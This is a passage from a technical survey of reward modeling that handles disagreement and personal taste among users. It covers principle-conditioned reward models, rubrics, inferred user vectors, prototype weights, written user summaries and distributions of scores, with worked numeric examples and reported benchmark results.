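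Results for individual users varied widely around the average. For two of them, the model began at 31% and 37% because its default assumptions conflicted with their tastes, and it reached about 76% with 32 choices. For another, it rose only from 53% to about 60%. Real people would probably need to make more choices, because they are less consistent than a language model playing a role.

### Reward models that read written principles

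Since 2025, several reward models have taken a written principle as an ordinary part of their input. A developer can change what counts as a good response by editing that principle, without collecting new comparisons.

For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 of them and kept the other 50 for testing. Given a principle, a prompt and several responses, the model writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses. On the test principles it ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the language model it started from and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. A version without the principles reached 67.4%. GPT-4.1's score may be inflated because it was one of four language models whose combined judgments supplied the correct answers, although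 human annotators checked the rankings.

The same researchers used their reward model to train a language model with one written principle and 2,000 prompts, but no new preference data. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently and offer alternatives, without refusing harmless ones. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests than before and kept a high refusal rate for unsafe ones.

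*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) took its principles from human feedback. A language model turned annotators' written comments on responses into yes-or-no principles, such as whether the code was readable. The reward model learned to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response to a given prompt satisfied a given principle. Its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so it needs to generate only one word. The training data covered 1,414 distinct principles. The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators had raised something similar, which removed mistakes but also criteria that only one person cared about.

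This model chose correctly in 91.6% of cases on PrincipleBench, a test the team built from human labels. A Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data got 89.5% without the principle as input, a difference of about ten of the 487 items. The test covers qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy, relevance and a lack of repetition, so a single reward can do well without any input specifying which quality is being judged. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a principle that reverses the usual choice.

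*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) addresses this weakness when creating training data. Language models score every response with and without the criterion. The method discards situations in which the criterion makes no difference, and favors pairs in which the criterion explains why one response wins.

Reward models score much lower on tests where the preferred response changes with the request. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four responses to each of 1,097 requests, then rewrote each request in four ways so that each response was the best answer to one version. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for the precise legal meaning, while a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 70.0% for ranking pairs and 49.3% for picking the best of four responses, where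 guessing would give 25%.

In this test the situation is part of the prompt, so even an ordinary reward model can condition on it, though many do so unreliably. The model with the best pairwise score gave the same ranking for three paraphrases of a request only 58% of the time. A far larger language model, prompted to rank all four responses at once, was consistent only 16% of the time. The requests and responses are synthetic and differ only in style, so the results are weak evidence about conflicts over values.

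*EVALUESTEER* (2025) includes users' values. Describing a user's values or preferred style raised reward models' accuracy by about 12 points. Even with a full description, no model exceeded 75%, although the researchers had selected items whose answer was clear from that description. Applying a preference in every situation is also a mistake. *PairPref* (2026) pairs a situation in which a stored preference should shape the answer with one in which the model should ignore it, and a model that always applies the preference earns no credit for telling them apart.

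### Who supplies the context?

All these models need somebody to write the principle or describe the situation, and most messages include neither. If a model guesses wrong, it can make a larger error than if it had used the average. In the ibuprofen example, treating a doctor as a layperson gives a score of −1 instead of +2, an error of 3, while using the average of −0.4 gives an error of 2.4.

Early attempts to guess the context achieved little. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a context for Chatbot Arena votes from the prompt and the two responses, which raised their trained model's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which response the voter had chosen, but a context inferred this way can reveal the answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Principles that language models wrote for themselves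 barely helped, but accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4 points when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores, which also requires knowing the answer.

Much of the recent work on guessing uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular request. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a rubric can define the score as

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y),

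where s(c_k, x, y) measures how well response y meets criterion c_k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. For the ibuprofen question, the criteria might be correct drug facts, plain language and advice on when to seek help. A doctor's rubric would give plain language little or no weight.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that finding the criteria is harder than applying them. Experts wrote rubrics for 1,147 comparisons after reading only the request, so they could not tailor the criteria to either response. Systems that wrote their own rubrics chose the better response about 58% of the time, and using the human rubrics raised accuracy by 27 points. The systems often missed requirements that people leave unsaid, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for the elderly. The benchmark uses pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface,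 so accuracy on ordinary pairs should be higher. It also includes only criteria that the experts agreed on, so the gap concerns shared expectations. Criteria that vary from person to person should be even harder to guess.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, fell from 57.0% to 50.6% on a standard test when it used rubrics it had written itself. Of the failures they examined, 34% involved missing criteria and 24% involved rigid or irrelevant criteria. Training the rubric writer does not necessarily solve this. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge together, rewarding them when the judge picks the response that people preferred. When Yue and colleagues tested this system,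 the judge did slightly better without the rubrics. Training on pooled choices also gives the rubric writer no way to learn whether an asker is a doctor.

One reply is to give the judge reusable instructions so that it doesn't start afresh with every message. Yue and colleagues used 100 labeled cases per domain to write such instructions, including which considerations come first and how to handle ties. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same test to 70.5%. The instructions give the judge a sensible default for a whole domain, but they don't identify who is asking.

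Sometimes the developer already knows the context. A hospital that provides an assistant for its physicians can say so in the system prompt. Pitis and colleagues imitated this by writing a short context for each category of two existing benchmarks, and their model's accuracy rose by about 3 points on both.

The system can also ask users about their situation. In the ibuprofen example, the plain reply is best if the system doesn't know whether the user is a doctor. Asking first would let the 20% who are doctors receive the technical reply, which is better for them by 2, so the average gain is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The question is worth asking if its burden on the average user, in time and annoyance, is less than 0.4. Asking would gain nothing if no answer could reverse the choice between the replies, so Sen's test is a useful guide to when to ask.

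Choosing which question to ask is harder than this example suggests. The language models in Malaviya and colleagues' study produced an average of nine follow-up questions per query, and human judges considered about 76% of a sample of these questions important. Few people would answer nine questions to get a response about coffee, and the grieving user might not want to answer even one about religion before being comforted.

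## Preferences that belong to a person

Two people in the same situation may still want different replies. Two grieving users might share a faith, yet one might find several paragraphs of sympathy comforting while the other would prefer two sentences. If a system can learn such tastes from a person's past choices, it doesn't have to ask about them.

Suppose people judge a reply only by its warmth and brevity, written as a pair of numbers. A long, warm reply is (2, 0) and a short, plain one is (0, 2). Each person gives the two features their own weights, and a reply's score is the sum of each feature times its weight. If Ana's weights are (1, 0.5), she scores the warm reply at 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 and the short one at 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The difference is 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula her chance of choosing the warm reply is σ(1), or about 73%. Ben's weights are (0.2, 1), so his scores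 are 0.4 and 2, and his chance of choosing the warm reply is σ(−1.6), or about 17%.

A single reward model trained on equal numbers of Ana's and Ben's choices would predict that people pick the warm reply 45% of the time. It would score the short reply about 0.2 higher, even though Ana prefers the warm one and Ben's preference for the short one is much stronger than that. To fit both people, a reward model needs some representation of the person as an input. Researchers have tried a vector that a neural network infers, a set of personal weights on shared features, and a description in ordinary words.

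### Inferring a user vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent a person's taste as an unknown vector z and give it to the reward model along with the prompt and response. Apart from that, the choice formula stays the same:

P(A preferred to B, given z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)).

The system has to estimate z from the person's choices. Suppose half of its users are like Ana and half are like Ben, so it starts with a 50% probability that a new user is like Ana. If the new user picks the warm reply, which Ana does 73% of the time and Ben 17%, that probability rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.17), or 81%. After three such choices it is 99%. The predicted chance that this user will pick the next warm reply rises from 45% before any choices to 63% after one and 72% after three.

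Variational preference learning (VPL) trains a neural network, called the encoder, to make a similar estimate for real tastes, which don't come in two known types. A language model first turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers. The encoder combines the chosen and rejected responses in each of the person's past comparisons, then combines the comparisons. It outputs a bell curve for each number in z, where the mean is the best guess and the variance is the uncertainty. The system draws z from these curves, and a small network uses z to score new responses.

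The encoder and the reward model train together. For each user, training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z)) + λ · KL(q(z | choices), p(z)).

The first term is the usual loss for a choice. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this user, p is a standard bell curve centered on zero, and KL measures how far apart they are. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty, which discourages the encoder from memorizing each person's choices. Compared with ordinary training, the method only needs an extra record of which choices came from the same annotator, without anyone's name, age or country.

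A new user would answer two to eight questions from a fixed set, each a choice between two responses. The encoder turns the answers into a vector without retraining. A question that Ana and Ben would answer the same way would not help tell them apart, so VPL can pick the questions whose answers should most reduce the uncertainty about z. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed for the same performance.

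The choices leave the scale of each person's scores poorly determined. If someone always picks the warm reply, widening the gap between the scores always lowers the loss a little more, so the final gap depends partly on when training stops. Poddar and colleagues found that different user vectors produced scores on very different scales, which makes it hard to train one language model for all users. Their remedy replaces the score of response A with

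the average of σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)) over other responses B,

which always lies between 0 and 1. This is the Borda count that the model predicts for that one person. It puts responses in the same order as the original scores, so it does not cause the reversals that can happen when a Borda count combines several people's choices. If the short reply is the only alternative, the warm reply gets 0.73 for Ana and 0.17 for Ben. In a simulated maze, Poddar and colleagues found that rescaling helped the trained system reach each user's preferred destination more often. Like any Borda count, however, the new scale hides how strongly people feel.

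The main language test used simulated users based on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Each simulated user was assigned one of these qualities and always chose the response rated higher for it. The researchers removed pairs of responses on which all users agreed. With two types of user, VPL predicted 76% of choices correctly using the language model Llama 2, while a single reward model got 47%. With four types and the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 61% and 53%. VPL still beat the single reward model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers that users gave about themselves, but did no better when they reversed half, which made the answers useless.

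### When the model ignores the user

Kim and Kim (2026) could not reproduce this large advantage in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which tested VPL with newer Llama models on the same kinds of simulated users. With two types of user, VPL and a single reward model were both about 62% accurate, within about 0.1 points of each other. With four types, both were about 57% accurate. The single reward model scored only 47% on two types in the original paper, so the tests were probably not identical.

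With four types of user, the reward model had learned to ignore the user vector. Early in training, the vector is an unreliable summary of a few long texts and does little to improve predictions, so the reward model can reduce its loss more easily by learning from the prompt and response. Meanwhile, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by producing the same standard normal distribution for every user. The vector then contains no information about the user, and the reward model scores a response the same way for everyone. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models with similar encoders.

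Kim and Kim detect it with a swap test. They exchange the chosen and rejected responses in all of one user's choices to create an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes. A working encoder should give the two users different vectors. In a simple test where users preferred either cats or dogs, a 3-billion-parameter model passed. Swapping the choices reversed the sign of the vector's mean and left its variance unchanged, as expected, because the swapped choices are equally informative but express the opposite preference. With an 8-billion-parameter model, neither the mean nor the variance changed, so the encoder failed to distinguish the two users.

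They also counted how many of the vector's numbers varied noticeably between users. With four types of user, none did at either model size, whichever of the three penalty strengths they used. But a vector that varies may still be useless. In one run with two types of user, 88% of its numbers varied, but accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for a single reward. Replacing the person's vector with random noise is a more direct check. When the vector had collapsed, this made almost no difference to the predictions.

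Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, has three parts. The first adds a term to the loss that rewards the encoder for passing the swap test:

½ [1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)] + ½ η [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)].

Here μ is the mean of the user's vector, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, and μ_swap and ℓ_swap are the same quantities after the swap. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The term is smallest when the swap reverses the mean and leaves the direction of ℓ unchanged, and η sets the balance between the two. The second part is a flow, a series of transformations that lets the distribution take more complicated shapes than a bell curve. The flow also separates information that reverses when the choices are swapped from information that stays the same. The third part uses the finished vector to stretch and shift the numbers that represent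 each response, so that the vector affects the score more directly.

With four types of user, the remedy raised accuracy from about 57% to 62% for both model sizes. With two types, it added only about one point. The new loss term contributed less than the method's name suggests. With that term alone, the 8-billion-parameter model still collapsed and scored 57.2%. The other two parts together reached 62.1%, and adding the loss term raised this to 62.2%. The flow was the essential part, although it relies on the same swap.

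Kim and Kim also reduced the number of choices from each user to between two and four. Accuracy fell to 58.1%, barely above the single reward's 56.9%. Preventing collapse lets the reward model use information about the person, but a few choices between long texts may not contain much of that information.

### Shared features and personal weights

Another approach is to learn features from everybody's choices and estimate only a few weights for each person, as in the example of Ana and Ben. If the features are fixed, the chance that someone chooses A over B is

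σ(w · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)]),

where φ lists a response's features, w lists the person's weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Finding w is then ordinary logistic regression, a standard statistical method that takes very little computing. Suppose a new user starts with the average of Ana's and Ben's weights, (0.6, 0.75), which predicts a 43% chance of choosing the warm reply. The user chooses it. A typical small correction to the weights changes them to about (0.89, 0.46) and raises the prediction to 70%. The same correction would follow an accidental click, so with only a few choices the result depends heavily on the starting weights and the size of each correction.

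One pair also can't determine both weights. Ana's weights predict that she will choose the warm reply over the short one 73% of the time, but weights of (3, 2.5) predict the same rate, because only the difference between the two weights matters for this pair. A second question could distinguish them by comparing a warm reply with a plain one of the same length. Ana would choose the warm one 88% of the time, while someone with a warmth weight of 3 would choose it more than 99% of the time.

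Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, limit the possibilities further by treating each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. A prototype is a typical pattern of preferences that the method learns from the data. In one version, the score is

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · ⟨f(y), g_k(x)⟩,

where f(y) represents the response, g_k(x) represents what prototype k wants for this prompt, and the angle brackets measure how well the two match. The weights w_k cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In another version, each person has an ideal point, a weighted average of the prototypes' ideal points, and prefers responses close to it. The training process learns f, the prototypes and the known users' weights together. For a new user, it fixes everything else and fits only that user's weights.

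Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, with simulated users who preferred either longer or shorter summaries. With two prototypes, it predicted 92.8% of choices by users in the training data and, after ten choices each, 91.6% of choices by new users. An earlier personalized method, P-DPO, scored 91.0% for known users but 55.3% for new ones, because it treated every new user alike. This result shows that a model can predict a new person's preferences from a few choices if it has already learned the relevant difference between people. However, length is an unusually easy difference to learn, and the number of prototypes matched the number of user types.

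The paper also includes a proof, for a simplified version of PAL, of how the error for new users shrinks with more data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra error compared with the best possible shared model and personal weights is at most

√[(D² + DK²) / N] + √(K / m),

where D is the number of dimensions used to represent a response, K is the number of prototypes, N is the number of people in the training data, and m is the number of choices from the new user. The first part comes from learning the shared model and falls as more people contribute. The second comes from learning one person's weights. Its size depends on K, which may be only two or five, and not on D, which may be in the thousands. Halving it still takes four times as many choices from the new user.

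A mixture of prototypes cannot represent someone whose tastes fall outside the prototypes' range. If Ana and Ben were the only prototypes, every mixture would predict that a person chooses the warm reply between 17% and 73% of the time. Someone who chose it 95% of the time would get the same prediction as Ana, 73%, however many questions they answered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive.

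Several other methods combine shared reward functions using personal weights. *LoRe* (Bose and colleagues, 2025) keeps the number of shared functions small so that each person needs few weights. PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), chooses questions that are informative about a new user's weights. Barreto and colleagues (2025) learn general "reward features" from many people's choices, then fit a new person's weights on those features. Meta Reward Modeling (2026) trains the starting weights so that a few corrections, like the one in the example above, produce good predictions for a new person.

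Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from past choices included in its input. The network uses the same weights for everyone, including new users.

They prove that a simple version of this network can fail for some users even with unlimited examples. The network counts each of a person's answers as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the difference in features between the two replies, averages the results, and then applies one fixed linear transformation. Suppose warmth is the only feature and the replies in every pair differ by 2. Someone with a warmth weight of 1 gives an average answer of 0.76, and someone with a weight of 3 averages 0.995. A multiplier that correctly turns 0.76 into 1 turns 0.995 into only 1.3 instead of 3. The network then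 underestimates how consistently the second person chooses warm replies, and with several features, such errors can distort their relative weights.

The proof does not establish the paper's claim that adaptation from binary choices is fundamentally impossible. A network that could apply a curve instead of a fixed multiplier would recover the weight of 3, and so would logistic regression with enough choices.

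Response time can also supply the missing information. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold, so they decide faster when their preference is stronger. Dividing the average answer by the average time gives a number proportional to the difference in scores. Sun and colleagues tested this on 42 people's real choices between pairs of foods. Given 16 past choices from a group of people missing from the training data, the network predicted 63.1% of their other choices without response times and 70.5% with them. Response times would be harder to interpret when people choose between chatbot replies, because much of the time goes into reading.

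### Describing the user in words

Vectors and weights compress a person's choices into a few numbers. A language model can instead write a description, such as "prefers short answers with sources". GPT-4 Turbo did this in the user-profile test in the previous section. Two newer methods also train the model that writes the description.

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, call their method PLUS. It trains two language models in a loop. One, the summarizer, reads a user's past conversations and writes a short summary, z. The other, the reward model, reads the summary and scores two new responses. The summarizer then receives a reward of

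log σ(r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z)),

which is higher when the summary helped the reward model predict the user's choice. Reinforcement learning makes such summaries more likely. Next, the reward model trains on the new summaries using the usual loss, and the loop repeats.

Without this training, summaries often describe the wrong things. In a test where simulated users preferred reading about either cats or dogs, an untrained summarizer wrote that one user liked short, factual information, while the trained one wrote that the user was interested in cats and not in dogs. A stronger language model didn't solve the problem. On UltraFeedback with two types of simulated user, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's summaries reached 59.3% accuracy, compared with 69.9% using summaries from the trained summarizer, a far smaller model.

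In the same test with a smaller reward model, PLUS reached 69.4%, compared with 58.1% for a single reward and 58.4% for VPL. A reward model given the user's true preference scored 69.1%, so the summaries contained nearly everything the model could use. With four types of user, PLUS reached 62.1% and the model given the true preference reached 70.6%, so the summaries left out more. PLUS also worked almost as well when given only the responses users had chosen, without the rejected ones. This matters in practice because most chatbots show one response at a time.

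*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that writes a new description of the user for each request, based on three of their past choices. It then lists weighted criteria for the request and scores each response against them. When one real user asked for music recommendations, the model gave the most weight to specific, useful suggestions. For the same user's question about whether people are responsible for immoral acts, it added a criterion for exploring several philosophical views. A fixed user vector stays the same across requests, so the reward model that uses it has to make such adjustments itself.

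The training has three stages. First, OpenAI's o3 model writes example evaluations using both the past choices and any preferences the user has stated. The researchers filter these examples, and a smaller Llama model learns to imitate them. In the second stage, the model no longer sees the stated preferences and must infer them from the choices. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of

0.5 × coverage + 1 × correct,

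where "coverage" is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the user's stated preferences, and "correct" is 1 if the chosen response received the higher score and 0 otherwise. The third stage gradually adds harder comparisons and drops the coverage rating. On choices by users of Chatbot Arena, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.8% after the first stage, 71.1% after the second and 72.7% after the third.

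P-GenRM can also repeat its evaluation and average the scores, which reduces the effect of one bad guess about the user. It groups users into 50 prototypes and can add evaluations based on the preferences of similar users. Combining 16 evaluations based on the user's own choices with eight based on similar users' preferences raised accuracy to 75.9%. Using 32 evaluations based only on the user's own choices reached 75.6%, so most of the gain was available without other people's data. Relying only on similar users reduced accuracy to 66.9%.

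### Results with real users

Most of the large gains above come from simulated users, who have one clear preference and always follow it. Real people's choices are less consistent, and their preferences overlap. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 participants in PRISM, a collection of conversations between people from many countries and various language models. Earlier researchers had selected these data to contain choices that personalization might help predict. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

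| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| VPL (inferred vector) | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| PAL (weights on prototypes) | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| SynthesizeMe (fixed written description) | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 24 evaluations averaged | 75.9 | 68.1 |

VPL and PAL did worse than a single reward model that used no information about the user. The comparison may favor the single reward model, because the researchers trained it on the data before selection. Still, any method that models both general quality and personal taste can lose more on the first than it gains on the second. P-GenRM beat the single reward model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM, and by 2.3 and 2.8 points with a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of this may come from writing out an evaluation before scoring, which the single reward model does not do.

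Nam and colleagues ran a separate test on PRISM with 1,000 users and reached similar conclusions. The models were given five of each person's conversations and predicted choices in a sixth. PLUS got 62.9% right, VPL 60.4% and a single reward 59.8%. A model that represents a range of possible scores but has no information about the user got 61.8%. Information about the user therefore accounts for perhaps one point of PLUS's three-point gain over the single reward.

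Even perfect knowledge of a person would not make it possible to predict their choices with 100% accuracy. In the small study described earlier, ten people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If their two answers were independent draws from stable preferences, no predictor could be right more than 80% of the time. The limit may be different for PRISM and Chatbot Arena, which involved different people and tasks, but the result suggests that a gain of a few points is a larger share of the possible improvement than it first appears.

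Another difficulty is separating personal taste from image quality in tests on real choices between images. PAL predicted 70.5% of choices in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's preferences between AI-generated images, while the previous best model predicted 68.0%. But Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat existing models even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same reward. They suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed most of the differences between people. The gain therefore shows that PAL learns image quality well, but is little evidence that it learns personal taste.

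### What a new user has to provide

The methods need different amounts of information about each person. VPL's tests used two to eight choices per person, PAL's used ten to twenty, and P-GenRM uses three. P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one past choice to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, then levelled off at 72.5% with four. With one or two choices it did worse than the single reward, so a system that personalizes too early may serve new users badly. PLUS can use ordinary conversations without comparisons, but a new user has to have some conversations first.

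Simulated tests make adaptation to new users look easier than it is. After training on people who preferred cats or dogs, PLUS predicted 93.7% of choices by new users who preferred birds or rabbits. A reward model given the users' past choices without a summary got 72.5%, and VPL got 44.8%, which is no better than guessing. But Nam and colleagues report that all the personalized reward models they tested, including PLUS, performed poorly on real PRISM users who were not in the training data.

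The PLUS summaries of these new users helped some stronger language models more than others. When GPT-4o had to guess which response a new user preferred, adding the summary raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% with or without the summary, so it predicted new users' choices better without any personal information than GPT-4o did with it.

P-GenRM's test on new users is harder to interpret. The researchers used three past interactions per person to rank the answers of six language models. Other language models produced the ranking treated as correct, using a list of each person's requirements. The average rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.64 for P-GenRM and 0.62 for a much larger language model without special training. The difference is small, only six models were ranked, and no user chose between the answers.

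Written descriptions have a clearer advantage in letting users see what the system has inferred. Nobody can tell by looking at a VPL vector whether it represents a dislike of long answers. Weights are easier to read if the features have names, such as warmth or brevity, but learned features and prototypes usually don't. A user could read and correct a PLUS summary, which Nam and colleagues suggest but did not test. Readable summaries can still be too vague to check. One for a real PRISM user begins, "Preferences lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity", which most people could accept as a description of themselves. A specific summary may record sensitive information that the person mentioned in passing, such as health problems or religious beliefs. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training, but for a grieving user that could remove the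 fact that matters most.

A new user has no past choices for any of these methods to use. PAL can start them with the average of existing users' weights. If half the population is like Ana and half is like Ben, this predicts a 43% chance that the new user will choose the warm reply. That is close to the population's true average of 45%, but it would mean the new user is nearly indifferent, when they almost certainly have a definite preference.

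## Representing a spread of judgments when the user is unknown

A reward model that has no information about a new user can still show that people disagree. It can record that some people value the religious reply to the grieving user highly and others dislike it, instead of giving the reply one middling score. To do this, some researchers give each response a distribution of scores, and others train a set of complete reward functions, each of which scores every response from one point of view.

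Suppose 70% of the population are nonbelievers, who value the secular, neutral and religious replies at 2, 1 and 0, and the other 30% are believers, who value them at 0, 1 and 2. The score distribution for the secular reply has 70% of its weight on 2 and 30% on 0, and the one for the religious reply has 30% on 2 and 70% on 0. A set of reward functions would instead contain one function for each group, weighted 70% and 30%.

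Score distributions don't show which opinions the same person holds. Everybody in this population likes exactly one of the secular and religious replies. But a developer who treated the two scores as independent would calculate that 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of people dislike both, and would wrongly conclude that showing users both replies would leave a fifth of them with nothing they liked. The set of reward functions correctly shows that everyone would like one of the two.

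Drawing scores independently also creates false disagreement about similar responses. Suppose two versions of the religious reply differ only in a typo, and everyone values the corrected version 0.1 more. Independent draws would pair a believer's score for the uncorrected version with a nonbeliever's score for the corrected one 21% of the time, so the corrected version would win only 79% of comparisons when it should win all of them.

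### A distribution of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning, and it comes in two forms. The mean-and-variance form gives each response a bell curve with mean μ and variance v. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[v(A) + v(B)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As usual, training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of each observed choice.

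Choices carry information about the variance because comparisons involving a divisive response have less predictable results. Suppose people's scores for one response have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and everyone agrees on the scores of the responses it is compared with. It beats an excellent response with a score of 3 in 16% of comparisons, and loses to a poor one with a score of −1 in 16%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, both figures would be almost zero.

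The categorical form gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed, evenly spaced list. It can represent two separate camps, whereas a bell curve puts most people in the middle. The chance that A beats B is the total probability of the combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. In the grief example, this gives 49% + ½ × 42% = 70% for the secular reply over the religious one, which is correct. A model can therefore predict choices between two responses correctly while being wrong about how many people like both.

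Both forms allow developers to estimate how much hidden context affects a dataset. The measure is

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response),

where the first variance is taken across responses. An r² of 1 means that the response alone explains the score, and lower values mean that hidden context matters more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments described earlier. With the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. With the categorical form, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both forms therefore detected the mixture without any label for it. r² is useful for comparing datasets with the same form, but a single value means little by itself, since 0.53 was the result for the mixture in one form and for harmlessness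 alone in the other. A low r² can also come from careless annotation as well as from a conflict of values.

The researchers then used the spread to penalize divisive responses. They replaced each response's mean score with the 1st percentile of its distribution, the score that 99% of the distribution exceeds. The table shows how often each model trained on the mixture scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak above a safe one, and how often it chose the more helpful response to ordinary prompts.

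| | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both forms of distribution did worse than the single reward when the researchers used the mean, so the improvement came from the cautious rule. That rule suits jailbreaks, where a response that is good by one standard and terrible by another should usually be avoided. For the grieving user, it would penalize the religious and secular replies and favor the neutral one, even though nobody in the example likes that reply best.

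### A set of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward functions whose disagreements match those of the population. Each function r_j has a weight α_j, and the weights add up to 1. The set predicts that the share of people who prefer A to B is

p̂(x, A, B) = the sum of α_j over all functions with r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B).

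The set is pairwise calibrated if this share matches the real share for every pair of responses. The two reward functions in the grief example match it exactly, predicting 70% for each of the three comparisons. The closest single reward function predicts 64% for two of them and 76% for the third.

A small set can be nearly calibrated. If a developer could copy the preferences of k people drawn at random, the expected squared error in any predicted share would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 people would give a typical error of 10 percentage points or less. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε can always reduce the average squared error to ε. But unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, even for a single prompt with every share known.

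Their practical method therefore builds the set one function at a time. The researchers train the first function on the share of annotators who preferred each response. They then subtract the set's predicted shares from the real ones, train the next function on the difference, and readjust the weights of all the functions. If the first function always prefers the secular reply but only 70% of annotators do, its prediction of 100% is 30 points too high, which pushes the next function toward the religious reply. The method requires several annotators per pair of responses, but no record of who they were.

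In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four reward functions had a lower squared error than any single function that predicts either 0% or 100% for each pair. Such functions are easy to beat, because on a pair that splits 70 to 30 they have an error of at least 0.3² = 0.09. Two exactly opposed functions with equal weights contain no information about what people prefer, but they would predict 50% for every pair and have an error of only 0.04 on this one. A single ordinary Bradley-Terry reward can also predict 70%. The stronger argument for a set is that each function represents a consistent point of view, and developers can train a separate language model on each one.

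Without annotators' identities, however, the points of view may not be ones that real people hold. Suppose half the population prefers religious replies to messages about grief, and half prefers short answers about coffee. One set could combine the preference for religious replies with a preference for short answers, and another could combine it with a preference for long ones. Both would be perfectly calibrated. A set can represent which opinions go together, but there is no way to tell from these data whether it has combined them correctly.

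A calibrated set might also contain an extreme reward function that nearly everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove functions that disagree with people far more often than the best function does, with a limited loss of calibration. This guarantee is weak when people are very divided. In MultiPref, the majority's share averages 63%, so even the best function disagrees with annotators about 37% of the time, and no function could disagree three times as often.

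### Choosing one response

A developer with a set of reward functions can, for example, show the user several replies, let the user select a point of view, or pick a function at random for each request. If one model must give the same kind of reply to everyone, the developer needs a rule for combining the functions, even if they know everyone's preferences completely.

Changing one number in the 90/10 case shows why. Both types of people still value the first reply at 0.5, and type A, 90% of the population, still values the second at 1, but type B now values the second at −2 instead of −10. The second reply's average utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the first, so both average utility and majority choice favor the second. A rule that protects the worst-off favors the first, because type B values it at 0.5 and the second at −2.

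### Protecting the worst-off group

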